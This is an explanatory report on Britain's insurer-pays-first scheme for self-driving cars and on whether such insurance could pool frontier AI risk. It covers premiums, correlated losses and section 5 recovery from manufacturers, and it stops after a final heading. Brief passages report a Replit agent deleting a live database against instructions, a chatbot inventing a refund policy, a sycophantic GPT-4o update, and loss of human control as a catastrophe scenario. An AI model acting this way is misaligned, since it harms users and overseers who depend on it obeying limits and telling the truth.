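# Insurer-pays-first compensation for self-driving cars as a model for pooling frontier AI risk

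## How accident victims are paid and why frontier AI is hard to insure

Under a pay-first scheme, a named payer, usually an insurer, compensates an accident victim at once, and responsibility is settled afterwards. Britain chose this design for self-driving cars in 2018, before any approved self-driving car was on its roads, because ordinary accident law relies on a driver being at fault and a self-driving car has no driver. People harmed by the most capable AI systems can likewise have nobody obviously careless to sue, which leaves them only a costly claim against the maker of a complicated product. Whether insurers could pay first there too depends on how accident compensation works and what kinds of losses AI can cause.

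### An ordinary crash

A driver in an English town turns across a cycle lane without looking, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. Her claim rests on negligence, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The collision alone does not prove that the driver was at fault, so she has to show it, but this is seldom hard. Courts measure every driver against an experienced, skilled and careful one, as the legal scholar Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, so a learner doing their best can still be negligent. Lawyers treat fault on the road as a matter of common sense and rarely call experts, and most cases settle before trial.

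British law requires motorists to carry liability insurance, which pays the people they injure, and the cyclist can claim directly from the insurer. If the driver had no policy or drove off, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, pays instead. The driver loses a no-claims discount and pays more in later years, but other motorists' premiums cover most of the cost of the broken leg. This sharing of losses among many insured parties is called pooling. If one driver in a thousand causes a £50,000 injury each year, a thousand drivers can cover it for £50 each.

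Pooling gives people less reason to prevent losses, because they no longer bear the whole of a loss themselves. Economists call the resulting drop in care moral hazard. A delivery company with full cover, for instance, may put off replacing worn tyres. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting, and charging careless customers more.

Compulsory insurance also addresses the problem of judgment-proof defendants, the people or firms that cannot pay the damages a court could order. For example, a courier with £2,000 in savings might cause a £500,000 spinal injury. The victim would not be fully compensated, and the courier has less reason to drive carefully than someone who could pay in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how a compulsory policy can restore this incentive by turning a remote liability into a regular premium,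 which falls if the insurer can see that the customer takes care. This does not work if the insurer cannot see how careful the customer is.

### When the software is at fault

Now suppose the car was driving itself and its software failed to recognise the cyclist. Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when the software of an Uber test car repeatedly misclassified a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and the car killed her. That car had a safety driver, who failed to intervene. A car that needs no supervision has no safety driver to sue, and the car itself cannot be sued because the law treats it as property.

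The same gap can arise when a human is driving. The law firm HSF Kramer gives the example of a cruise-control system that fails so suddenly that the driver has no time to react. The driver is not negligent, so the victim may have a claim only against the manufacturer.

That claim is a poor substitute. To prove negligence, the cyclist must first work out which company was at fault. One firm may have built the car, another the driving software, and others may have supplied the training data or a recent update. She then needs experts to read the logs and run simulations, and she must show that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm.

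Under strict liability, a victim can claim compensation without proving carelessness. English law once applied it to steamrollers, whose operators had to pay for any damage, however carefully they drove. Today the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the claimant must still prove the defect and show that it caused the injury. The Act covers "any goods or electricity", which fits badly with software sent over the air. The producer also escapes liability if the defect arose after the product was supplied, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Morgan concludes that such claims are not viable for the low sums at stake in most road accidents.

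The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* says that victims may neither know nor care whether the error was human or technical. A pay-first scheme lets them ignore the question. The official notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) describe how the insurer pays the victim first and then turns to recovery, its own claim against whoever was legally responsible. For example, an insurer that has paid an injured cyclist £40,000 tries to get that money back from the company whose software failed. The scheme does not make this product claim any easier. Morgan argues that the British scheme merely moves the difficulty from victims to insurers, although insurers can afford experts and can combine many small claims into one case worth fighting.

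### What a premium has to cover

An insurer that agrees to pay first must know what to charge. In its simplest form:

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for uncertainty

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size. Expenses include the cost of selling policies and handling claims. Insurers charge for uncertainty because they must hold enough capital to survive worse-than-average years, and investors want a return on that capital.

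A hypothetical example shows how much the last item matters. An insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, so the expected loss is $10,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's accident doesn't change the chance of another's, about ten firms claim in a typical year, and more than twenty claim in fewer than one year in 500. The insurer collects $10 million in premiums to cover the expected claims, and with another $10 million in capital it can pay every claim in almost any year.

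If all 1,000 firms instead run on the same AI model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits every firm, the expected loss is unchanged. But all the firms now claim together, for a total of $1 billion, in one year out of 100 on average, and none claim in the other years. Losses that arise together from one cause are called correlated losses. With expenses of $3,000 per firm and a 10% annual return on capital, the premiums are as follows.

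| | Independent losses | One fault hits all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses per firm | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Capital beyond expected losses | $10 million | $990 million |
| Charge for uncertainty per firm | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| Premium per firm | $14,000 | $112,000 |

Few firms would pay $112,000 a year to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Signing up more firms doesn't help, because 10,000 firms using the same model would together lose $10 billion if it failed.

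Real losses lie between these extremes, and a small amount of correlation does much of the damage. For *n* firms, each with probability *p* of a loss of size *L*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two firms' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss per firm (a measure of how far a year's result typically strays from the expected one) is:

*L* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)]

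With *ρ* at zero, the figure in the example falls from about $3,100 for 1,000 firms to about $1,000 for 10,000, so growth makes the insurer safer. With *ρ* at only 0.01, it never falls below about $9,950, nearly as much as the expected loss, however many firms join.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts six conditions for insurability from older insurance theory: losses are independent, they happen by chance, insurers can estimate them, they have an upper limit, customers can afford the premium, and neither intent nor moral hazard drives the losses. Leung and colleagues compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and single out the failure of a widely shared model as the clearest new problem. Most of the other threats resemble risks that insurers already know.

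For AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a longer version of the formula. They multiply the severity of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use, adjust the result for the system's design, the sector and the risk of correlated losses, and then add a profit margin. The premium is tied to the amount of use, called the exposure base, as a car premium can be tied to miles driven. Trout and colleagues would like to measure use by the volume of requests or text that a customer sends to a model, because revenue and headcount are poor indicators of how much a firm relies on AI. They consider the adjustment for correlated losses the most uncertain part of the calculation.

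### Frontier AI and three kinds of harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train them, and deployers such as banks, hospitals and software firms use them. By late 2026 much of that use is through agents, systems that take an instruction in plain language, make a plan and act on it with little or no human supervision, for example by placing orders, moving money or changing software. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. With its help, the maker of the Firefox browser shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

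This speed is awkward for insurers, who normally price from past claims. An annual policy may be covering a different kind of system by the time it ends. The evidence on whether the risk is rising or falling is mixed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but concedes that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The company has a commercial interest in the subject and employs *Underwriting the Agent Economy*'s lead author. The worst single incidents also seem to be getting more expensive, even if incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use.

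How much pooling can help depends on the kind of harm. The kind most like a car crash is individual injury, where an AI system harms one person or one business. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to change nothing. Such events mostly happen separately and cost amounts an insurer can absorb, even if the wrongful-death suits now reaching the courts settle for millions of dollars each.

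One fault can also harm many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could affect thousands of insured firms. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change within a week after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. The update did not cause an insurance crisis, but Trout and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to show how large the losses from a shared fault could be. That outage, a failure of conventional software, cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

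Spreading customers across several providers is a partial remedy. Many application developers keep a second provider in reserve, which protects them when the first one goes down. This helps less against a weakness common to all the models, such as a prompt that defeats every provider's safeguards or a flaw in a protocol that most agents use. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a similar warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think the danger is low or manageable for now, partly because insurers exclude it from their policies, but expect it to grow quickly as firms come to depend on agents.

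A catastrophe here means a single event too large for private insurers to pay for. Insurers use the word more loosely, for rare losses of roughly $100 million or more, many of which they can cover. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Across the whole market, Trout and colleagues expect limited private cover for AI disasters costing up to $50 billion and virtually none beyond that. Their examples of larger events are biological terrorism carried out with AI and loss of human control over an advanced system. For comparison, they estimate that American losses were roughly $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19.

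In the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks might reach $300 million, though accounts of the figure conflicted.

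Pooling helps little with frontier AI risk because there are only a handful of developers, and the losses from one disaster could exceed many decades of their premiums. Trout judged in 2025 that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion judgment from their own resources. But even a very rich company might be unable to pay a liability in the hundreds of billions, and no fund can compensate anyone for human extinction.

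Motor insurers can pay an injured cyclist first because crashes are numerous, mostly independent and small compared with the premiums that millions of drivers pay. Can a pay-first scheme also price the risk of harm from frontier AI and fund compensation for it, whether the harm is a single injury or a catastrophe? What data would the payer need?

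## The British Act of 2018 and the insurer's duty to pay first

British motor insurance covers the driver's liability. If software causes a crash, the driver may not be liable, and the policy may then pay the victim nothing. In July 2016 the government began work on a law to close this gap, although experts did not expect driverless cars before the mid-2020s.

### How the government settled on one insurer

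The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2016) set out the government's first plan. It argued that manufacturers could pay for crashes if every car drove itself, but that people and software would share the driving for a long time, sometimes within a single journey. After a crash, the manufacturer might blame the driver for failing to take back control, the driver might blame the software, and the victim would have to wait while they argued.

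The department proposed requiring owners of self-driving cars to buy insurance that also covered the manufacturer's liability for defective products. The policy would protect the person in the driving seat as well as people outside the car. The department wanted courts to keep deciding who was responsible under the existing law of negligence and product liability, rather than under a new strict liability regime.

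The consultation drew 428 responses, including 16 from insurance bodies, 14 from law firms and 5 from manufacturers. The government's reply, the Department for Transport's *Pathway to driverless cars* (2017), lists the problems that law firms found with the plan. Product liability insurance was optional, and the law regulated its terms less tightly than those of motor policies. Claims were possible only in the first ten years of a product's life, so a pedestrian hit by a twelve-year-old car might have received nothing. The legal scholar Channon (2019), in the article *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, adds that manufacturers might have used product liability defences against victims.

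*Driverless Cars*, by the Association of British Insurers and its research partner Thatcham Research, proposed an alternative in which motorists would keep buying one policy, covering both manual and automated driving. Insurers would pay claims and gain a new legal right to recover the money from carmakers, software companies or others. The proposal probably suited insurers commercially, because manufacturers that covered their own cars would have taken some of their business.

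In January 2017 the government adopted this single-insurer model and declined to rewrite product liability law for what would at first be a small number of vehicles. The insurer's duty to the victim no longer depended on anyone else being liable. The duty had two exceptions, for tampered or outdated software, and the Department for Transport described it as "otherwise unconditional". The government had rejected strict liability for road accidents in general, but it imposed something very close to it on insurers. Drivers and manufacturers remained liable only under the old rules.

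### When the insurer has to pay

Parliament passed the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* in July 2018, and Part 1, which deals with insurance, took effect on 21 April 2021. Section 2 makes the insurer liable if an automated vehicle that is insured at the time causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, and someone suffers damage as a result. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect.

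An "automated vehicle" is one on a list kept by the Secretary of State. To be listed, a vehicle must in the minister's opinion be able to drive itself safely in at least some situations, and it must be lawful to let it drive itself. A car that can drive itself safely but is not on the list falls outside section 2.

Under section 8, a vehicle is "driving itself" when nobody is controlling it and it is in a mode that does not require anyone to monitor it. The second condition depends on what the system requires, not on what the person in the car does. An owner who watches the road while a listed car drives itself therefore keeps the protection of section 2, but a driver who falls asleep using cruise control that requires supervision does not gain it.

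The insurer is liable even if the automated vehicle caused only part of the accident. Suppose a speeding van and a self-driving car collide and one of them hits a pedestrian. If both vehicles helped cause the accident, the pedestrian can claim from the self-driving car's insurer, which can then seek recovery from the van driver.

The person in the driving seat can also claim, because section 2 covers damage to "an insured person or any other person". Ordinary compulsory insurance does not cover drivers' own injuries, so drivers who want that cover must usually buy it separately. According to the 2016 consultation, a person who has properly handed over control is in effect a passenger, and so a potential victim.

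An injured driver's compensation can depend on whether the self-driving system was on. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport's call for evidence on the rules still to come, compares the two cases. If the system was on and caused the crash, the driver can claim compensation from the insurer. For a broken wrist, this could be thousands of pounds. If the system was off and the driver caused the crash, the driver pays an excess, may lose a no-claims discount and gets nothing for the injury without extra cover.

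Section 2 covers death, personal injury and damage to property. It excludes damage to the automated vehicle itself, goods it carries for payment, and property in the insured person's custody or control. If the car knocks down a neighbour's wall, the insurer must pay for the wall, but the owner needs other cover for the car. Purely financial losses do not count as damage either, so a shop that loses a day's trade because the crash closed the street has no claim under section 2.

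When a victim dies, relatives can claim against the insurer under the Fatal Accidents Act 1976. That Act allows a claim only where a wrongful act caused the death, and an insurer that has simply sold a policy has not committed one. Section 6 of the 2018 Act therefore treats the death as if the insurer's wrongful act had caused it. A similar provision protects children born disabled because of an accident that injured a parent.

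The insurer's liability for deaths and injuries has no upper limit. For property damage, section 2 applies the limit that the Road Traffic Act 1988 sets for ordinary compulsory insurance, which regulations raised from £1 million to £1.2 million per accident at the end of 2016. If a self-driving lorry did £5 million of damage to a building, the insurer would owe £1.2 million under that limit. To recover the rest, the building's owner could still sue the manufacturer or anyone else responsible, because the Act leaves their liability unchanged. Causally linked collisions, such as those in a motorway pile-up, count as one accident.

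Some public bodies and Crown vehicles do not have to carry motor insurance. If one of their automated vehicles is uninsured and causes an accident, the owner pays the victim in place of an insurer.

### Mistakes by the victim or the driver

An insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. This is the ordinary rule of contributory negligence, under which a court reduces compensation by the share of responsibility it thinks fair. The court normally compares the victim's fault with the defendant's, but here the insurer is not at fault, so the Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.

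Under section 3, the insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was "wholly due" to that person's negligence in letting the car start driving itself at the wrong time. This might apply to a driver who switches on a motorway system in a crowded town centre. If the software also performed badly, the accident was not wholly due to the driver's negligence, and the driver can still claim a reduced amount. A pedestrian whom the car hits can claim in either case.

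Otherwise, section 4 allows a policy to exclude or limit the insurer's liability in only two situations, both of which concern software. These exclusions and limits apply only to claims by insured people, although the insurer can sometimes recover from an insured person what it paid to someone else.

| Direct cause of the accident | Claim by an insured person | Claim by an injured cyclist |
|---|---|---|
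| Software changes that the policy prohibits | The policy can exclude it if that person made the changes or knew of them | The insurer pays, and can reclaim the money from the insured person responsible if the policy allows |
| Failure to install a safety-critical update | The policy can exclude it if that person knew, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical | The insurer pays, and can reclaim the money on the same terms |

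In the first situation, someone covered by a policy they did not take out, such as the owner's daughter, gets extra protection. The insurer can refuse to pay her or seek to recover money from her only if she knew at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited the changes.

These exclusions are a narrow answer to moral hazard. They give owners a reason to install updates and leave the software alone, while victims are still compensated if owners fail to do so. The rules are less clear when the owner is the one injured. The Department for Transport suggested in 2025 that a missed update or an unsafe load could also count as contributory negligence in an owner's injury claim. It expects the courts to decide this case by case.

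### An injured cyclist's claim

Suppose a listed car is driving itself at dusk when it turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist who has no lights. Her injuries, lost earnings and future care add up to £500,000. The missing lights make her 20% to blame, so the insurer's liability is:

£500,000 × (1 − 0.20) = £400,000

The insurer accepts these figures but argues that the car did not cause the accident, because the cyclist would have crashed anyway. Suppose both sides think a court has a one-in-eight chance of agreeing with the insurer. Leaving legal costs aside, her claim is then worth seven-eighths of £400,000, and they settle at £350,000. The insurer owes her this sum, and as soon as the settlement is binding it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was liable to her. The cyclist has not had to find out who wrote the software or what was wrong with it.

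Now suppose the crash happened because the owner had ignored a safety-critical update. The cyclist's claim is unchanged. The insurer may be able to demand the £350,000 from the owner, but most owners, like the courier with £2,000 in savings, are judgment-proof for a sum that size, so most of the loss would probably stay with the insurer. The risk of losing compensation for their own injuries may give owners a stronger reason to install updates than the risk of having to repay the insurer.

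### What victims must still prove

The cyclist must prove that the vehicle caused the accident and that it was driving itself at the time. She can check whether the model is on the list, but she can't see from the road whether a human or a computer was driving, so proving that depends on the vehicle's data.

A single policy makes this uncertainty less serious for her, because she claims from the same insurer either way. If the system was on, the insurer pays under section 2. If it was off, the insurer covers the human driver, but she has to prove that the driver was negligent. The person in the driving seat may have no claim at all if the system was off.

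Causation could be harder, because the Act does not say what it means for a vehicle to "cause" an accident. A self-driving car might brake sharply, and correctly, for a child who runs into the road, and an inattentive van driver might then hit it from behind. The crash would not have happened if the car had kept going, but few people would say that the car caused it. In ordinary negligence cases, courts handle such questions by asking who drove badly. Section 2 does not mention bad driving, so a judge would have to decide how much the quality of the car's driving matters. If it matters a great deal, the scheme could end up depending on fault, which it was meant to avoid.

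Channon finds several other gaps. The Act also doesn't define "accident", which could matter if someone hacks a car and crashes it on purpose. In *Charlton v Fisher*, an earlier case about conventional motor insurance, most of the Court of Appeal judges thought an accident could include deliberate damage. Their remarks were not binding, and Channon considers it an open question whether later courts would follow them for self-driving cars.

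The government clearly meant victims of hacking to be paid. The Department for Transport said in 2017 that insurers would not be able to exclude such claims, and the final Act contains no exclusion for them. But on a literal reading of section 8, a car might not be "driving itself" if a hacker takes over the steering, because the hacker is an individual controlling the vehicle. Channon points out that the Act does not say whether control and monitoring can be remote.

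Hacking also matters to insurers because one attack could affect many cars of the same model, causing correlated losses. Under section 2, insurers could not use the policy wording to protect themselves from those losses.

Channon also objects that the Act lets ministers list vehicles that drive "safely" without saying how safe they must be. A car could have to match an average driver, or do better than the best one. Members of Parliament proposed making the Secretary of State consult on the criteria and publish them, but the Act contains no such duty. This weakness in how ministers choose vehicles should not affect someone who has already been hit, because a listed vehicle counts as an automated vehicle whether or not the minister was right to list it.

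These points rest on a complaint about timing. Parliament wrote broad rules for a technology the public could not yet buy. Within four months of the Act's passage, the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, was consulting on parts of it. Channon accepts that broad terms help a law keep up with technology, but thinks they leave victims unsure of their legal position.

The history of ordinary motor insurance, which Channon also describes, is a good argument for acting early. Unclear definitions are probably a smaller problem for victims than decades without a reliable payer. Cars reached British roads in 1895, but Parliament did not deal with insurance for another 35 years. Even then, insurers could use terms in a driver's policy to avoid paying victims, and a 1934 reform removed only some of these loopholes. The 2018 Act avoids that mistake by forbidding nearly all exclusions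 from the start.

### Uninsured cars and the Motor Insurers' Bureau

The Motor Insurers' Bureau appeared 16 years after the first insurance law. The 2016 consultation promised to extend the bureau's role as payer of last resort to self-driving cars, so that nobody hit by one would be worse off than if a conventional car had hit them.

The 2018 Act does not settle how victims of uninsured self-driving cars would be compensated. Section 2 makes the insurer liable if there is one, and the owner liable if the vehicle is exempt from compulsory insurance. Neither rule applies if a private owner lets the policy lapse. In an ordinary uninsured crash, the Motor Insurers' Bureau covers what a negligent driver owes the victim. When an uninsured car was driving itself, there may be no negligent driver, and the victim could be left to bring the product liability claim that the Act was meant to spare her.

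In late 2025 the Department for Transport said it was working with the bureau to give victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles "a route to compensation", so the promise of 2016 was still unfulfilled.

### From a list to authorisation

A second law, the Automated Vehicles Act, will change which vehicles the scheme covers. Parliament passed it in May 2024 after a long review by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart. The Act replaces the minister's list with authorisation, a formal decision that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally using a particular feature.

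Milligan (2024) explains in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that a vehicle's authorisation must state how its self-driving feature switches on and off and where it can be used. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". This partly answers Channon's complaint about the word "safely". Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. Even so, Milligan expects injured people to go to the insurer first.

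The official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) confirm that insurers stay liable for authorised vehicles. Schedule 2 of the new Act amends the 2018 Act to that effect.

| | 2018 wording | Wording under Schedule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Vehicles on the Secretary of State's list | Vehicles authorised under the 2024 Act |
| "Driving itself" | No individual is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it | The vehicle is travelling with an authorised self-driving feature engaged |
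| Insurance | A policy is in force for the use of the vehicle | An insured person is using the vehicle |
| Ministers' report on the insurance rules | Due within two years of the list's first publication | Due within two years of the first authorisation |

The new definition of "driving itself" should make claims easier to decide. The parties can ask whether the feature was engaged, which the authorisation will define, instead of arguing about what counts as control or monitoring. The definition may also help victims of hacking, since a feature could still be engaged while a criminal interferes with it.

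The change to the insurance condition could, by contrast, weaken some victims' claims against the insurer. Suppose a thief takes a car whose owner has a valid policy, and the car injures someone while driving itself. Under the 2018 wording, the victim can argue that a policy was in force for the vehicle, but under the new wording the insurer can reply that the person using it was not insured. The victim might then need the bureau, which makes its unfinished role more important.

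Who must buy the policy will depend on the type of vehicle. The Department for Transport expects the registered keeper to insure a car that sometimes needs a human driver, with one policy covering both human driving and self-driving. For a fleet of driverless taxis, the licensed operator will probably have to buy the policy, which may also have to cover staff who help the cars remotely.

### The law in late 2026

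Part 1 of the 2018 Act has been in force for more than five years, but the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed no vehicles in May 2026. With no vehicle listed, no accident could fall under section 2, so no insurer could have had to pay a claim under it. If ministers have listed a vehicle since May, claims have been possible for only a few months.

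The change to authorisation has not happened either. In July 2026, the official text of section 2, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, still had its 2018 wording. The law firm Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected start for the rest of the 2024 Act. Until then, the scheme covers only the vehicles on the list.

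One part of the new law began early, and since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to seek permits for driverless passenger services under a pilot scheme. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* separates these pilots, which have no safety driver, from trials, in which a safety driver must be ready to take over. A pilot vehicle needs technical approval and a place on the 2018 list, and a passenger service needs a permit as well. A crash during a pilot could therefore produce the first claim under section 2.

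London's robotaxis do not yet operate without a driver. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit in each one, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the journey. At that time no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributes the delay to infighting at Transport for London, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall.

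These supervised rides fall outside the pay-first rule. The government's *Code of Practice* for trials confirms that a vehicle that needs monitoring is not legally "driving itself", however much of the steering the software does. A cyclist injured by one of these taxis must rely on ordinary accident law, which may leave her with only a product claim if the driver was not negligent.

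## Whether British insurers can recover the cost from manufacturers

The 2018 Act leaves any claim against the manufacturer to the insurer, so the victim doesn't have to bring one. The company whose software failed bears the cost of the crash if the insurer's claim succeeds. If the claim fails, or the insurer never brings one, motor premiums cover the cost.

### How section 5 works

Section 5 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* gives the insurer a right of recovery once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement fixes what the insurer owes the victim. Anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident is then "under the same liability" to the insurer. The time limit for the insurer's claim starts to run at that point, not on the day of the crash.

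The injured cyclist had a £400,000 claim but settled for £350,000 because of the doubt about causation. Suppose the insurer now sues the manufacturer, and the court finds that a software defect caused the accident. The manufacturer was liable to the cyclist for the full £400,000, so it now owes that sum to the insurer. The insurer keeps the £350,000 it paid out and owes the cyclist the rest:

£400,000 − £350,000 = £50,000

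She ends up with the full £400,000. Neither she nor the insurer can then claim more from the manufacturer, because section 5 limits their combined recovery to what the manufacturer owed her. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* describes insurers as limited to recovering what they paid, but section 5 allows them to recover more and gives the excess to the victim.

Such a surplus may be rare. If the manufacturer offers £350,000 plus legal costs, the insurer has no financial reason to hold out for more, because any extra would go to the cyclist. The insurer would also have to prove that the car caused the accident, after telling the cyclist that it did not.

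The Act stops insurers from using the general law on sharing liability between wrongdoers against anyone they can pursue under section 5. In their 2022 joint report, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission thought an insurer might still be able to bring the manufacturer into the victim's case before settlement, so that one court could decide both disputes.

### What the insurer has to prove

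Under section 5, the insurer can recover from a manufacturer, or anyone else, only if they were already liable to the cyclist under the ordinary law. Recovery from another motorist, such as the driver of a speeding van, should be fairly routine, because that driver's fault is easy to judge and the van has its own insurer. To recover from a manufacturer, the insurer must prove either negligence or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

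Negligence may become somewhat easier to argue as cars do more of the driving. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the panel's view is that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The insurer still has to show what the developer did carelessly.

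A claim under the 1987 Act avoids that question. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, however careful its maker was. The barrister McCormick (2022) notes in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* that courts can take marketing into account. A company that advertises a car as able to see in the dark therefore raises the level of safety people can expect from it.

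The test is hard to apply to a single crash. A car that hits one unlit cyclist may still be safer at dusk than almost any human driver. The insurer would argue that people can expect a self-driving car to notice what a careful driver would, and the manufacturer would reply that no sensor detects every unlit bicycle. Few reported cases offer guidance. According to *Product liability*, the Law Commission's web page for its current review of this law, those cases suggest that claimants face serious difficulty proving defect and causation in complex technical disputes.

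A car is plainly a product, including the software built into it, but it is doubtful whether software on its own is one too. The Taskforce concluded that strict liability typically applies only where AI is embedded in a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. An insurer therefore has a better strict liability claim against the carmaker than against a separate company that wrote the driving software.

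Software updates can make it even harder for insurers to recover the cost. Suppose a car leaves the factory in 2028 with software that recognises unlit cyclists, and an over-the-air update in 2030 breaks that ability. The carmaker can argue that the car was sound when supplied, while the company that wrote the update can argue that it never supplied any goods. The two Law Commissions found "considerable uncertainty" about whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to such updates.

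The insurer and the manufacturer can also disagree about whether the defence for undiscoverable defects applies. If software failed only in an unusual mix of low sun, wet road and reflective clothing, the manufacturer would say that nobody could have found the fault, and the insurer would say that more simulation would have revealed it. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, told the Law Commissions that it can be hard to establish what was known when a product went on sale, and harder still to work out which update made it defective. The insurer has no such defence against the cyclist's claim, so it bears the cost of defects that nobody could have discovered.

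The ten-year limit on product claims, which lawyers call the long-stop, now hurts the insurer instead of the victim, because the insurer must still pay after a crash involving an older car but can recover from the manufacturer only by proving negligence. The same could happen with a nine-year-old car if the victim's claim takes two years to settle.

The 1987 Act also covers only certain kinds of property damage, so an insurer that has paid for a wrecked shopfront may have to rely on negligence.

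### Reform in Britain and the European Union

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission knew about most of these weaknesses in 2022 and chose not to fix them for self-driving cars alone. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their joint report, calls the 2018 Act "good enough for now" and expects product liability to play only a limited role. According to the full report, this is because victims would claim under the 2018 Act, regulators would set safety standards, and the criminal law would deal with blame. Most product claims would be between insurers and manufacturers, who could often settle without going to court.

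The Commissions recommended that the government review product liability for all products together, so that cars would not have different rules from products such as medical devices. Of the 60 respondents to this consultation question, 42 agreed. Some of the others wanted faster action. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warned that insurance for self-driving cars might become unaffordable if product liability law was inadequate for them.

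The Commissions' reasoning is convincing with regard to victims, because they are paid either way. It gives less guidance on who should ultimately bear the cost. An out-of-court settlement depends on what each side expects a court to decide, so weak product liability law also weakens the insurer's position in negotiations.

The Law Commission has begun the wider review, and its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". Its consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Any change would then need legislation, so the first British claims against makers of self-driving cars will probably fall under the existing law.

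The European Union has moved faster than the UK to update its product liability rules. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new Product Liability Directive, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product in its own right. It applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so older cars stay under the previous rules.

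| Obstacle for the insurer | Great Britain now | Law Commission's provisional proposals | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as a product | Doubtful unless built into a physical product | Covered, however it is supplied | Covered, however it is supplied |
| Defects that arise after sale | The producer can escape liability | Clearer rules for products substantially modified after supply | The manufacturer stays liable for updates under its control |
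| Proof | The claimant must prove defect and causation | Courts could presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases, unless the producer disproves it | Courts can presume a defect or causation in some cases and order disclosure of evidence |
| Undiscoverable defects | The producer has a complete defence | The defence stays, with updates for digital products | The defence stays, but member states can restrict it |
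| Long-stop | Ten years | Restarts after a substantial modification by a producer; 25 years for latent harm | Restarts after a substantial modification; 25 years for latent injuries |

The proposed presumption of defect could help motor insurers most, because the manufacturer would have to explain what its own software did. However, the defence for undiscoverable defects would remain, and insurers would still bear some losses.

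The law firm CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland will also adopt the directive. But the pay-first rule applies only in Great Britain, so an insurer that pays for a crash in Leeds would not normally benefit from the directive.

### When a claim is worth bringing

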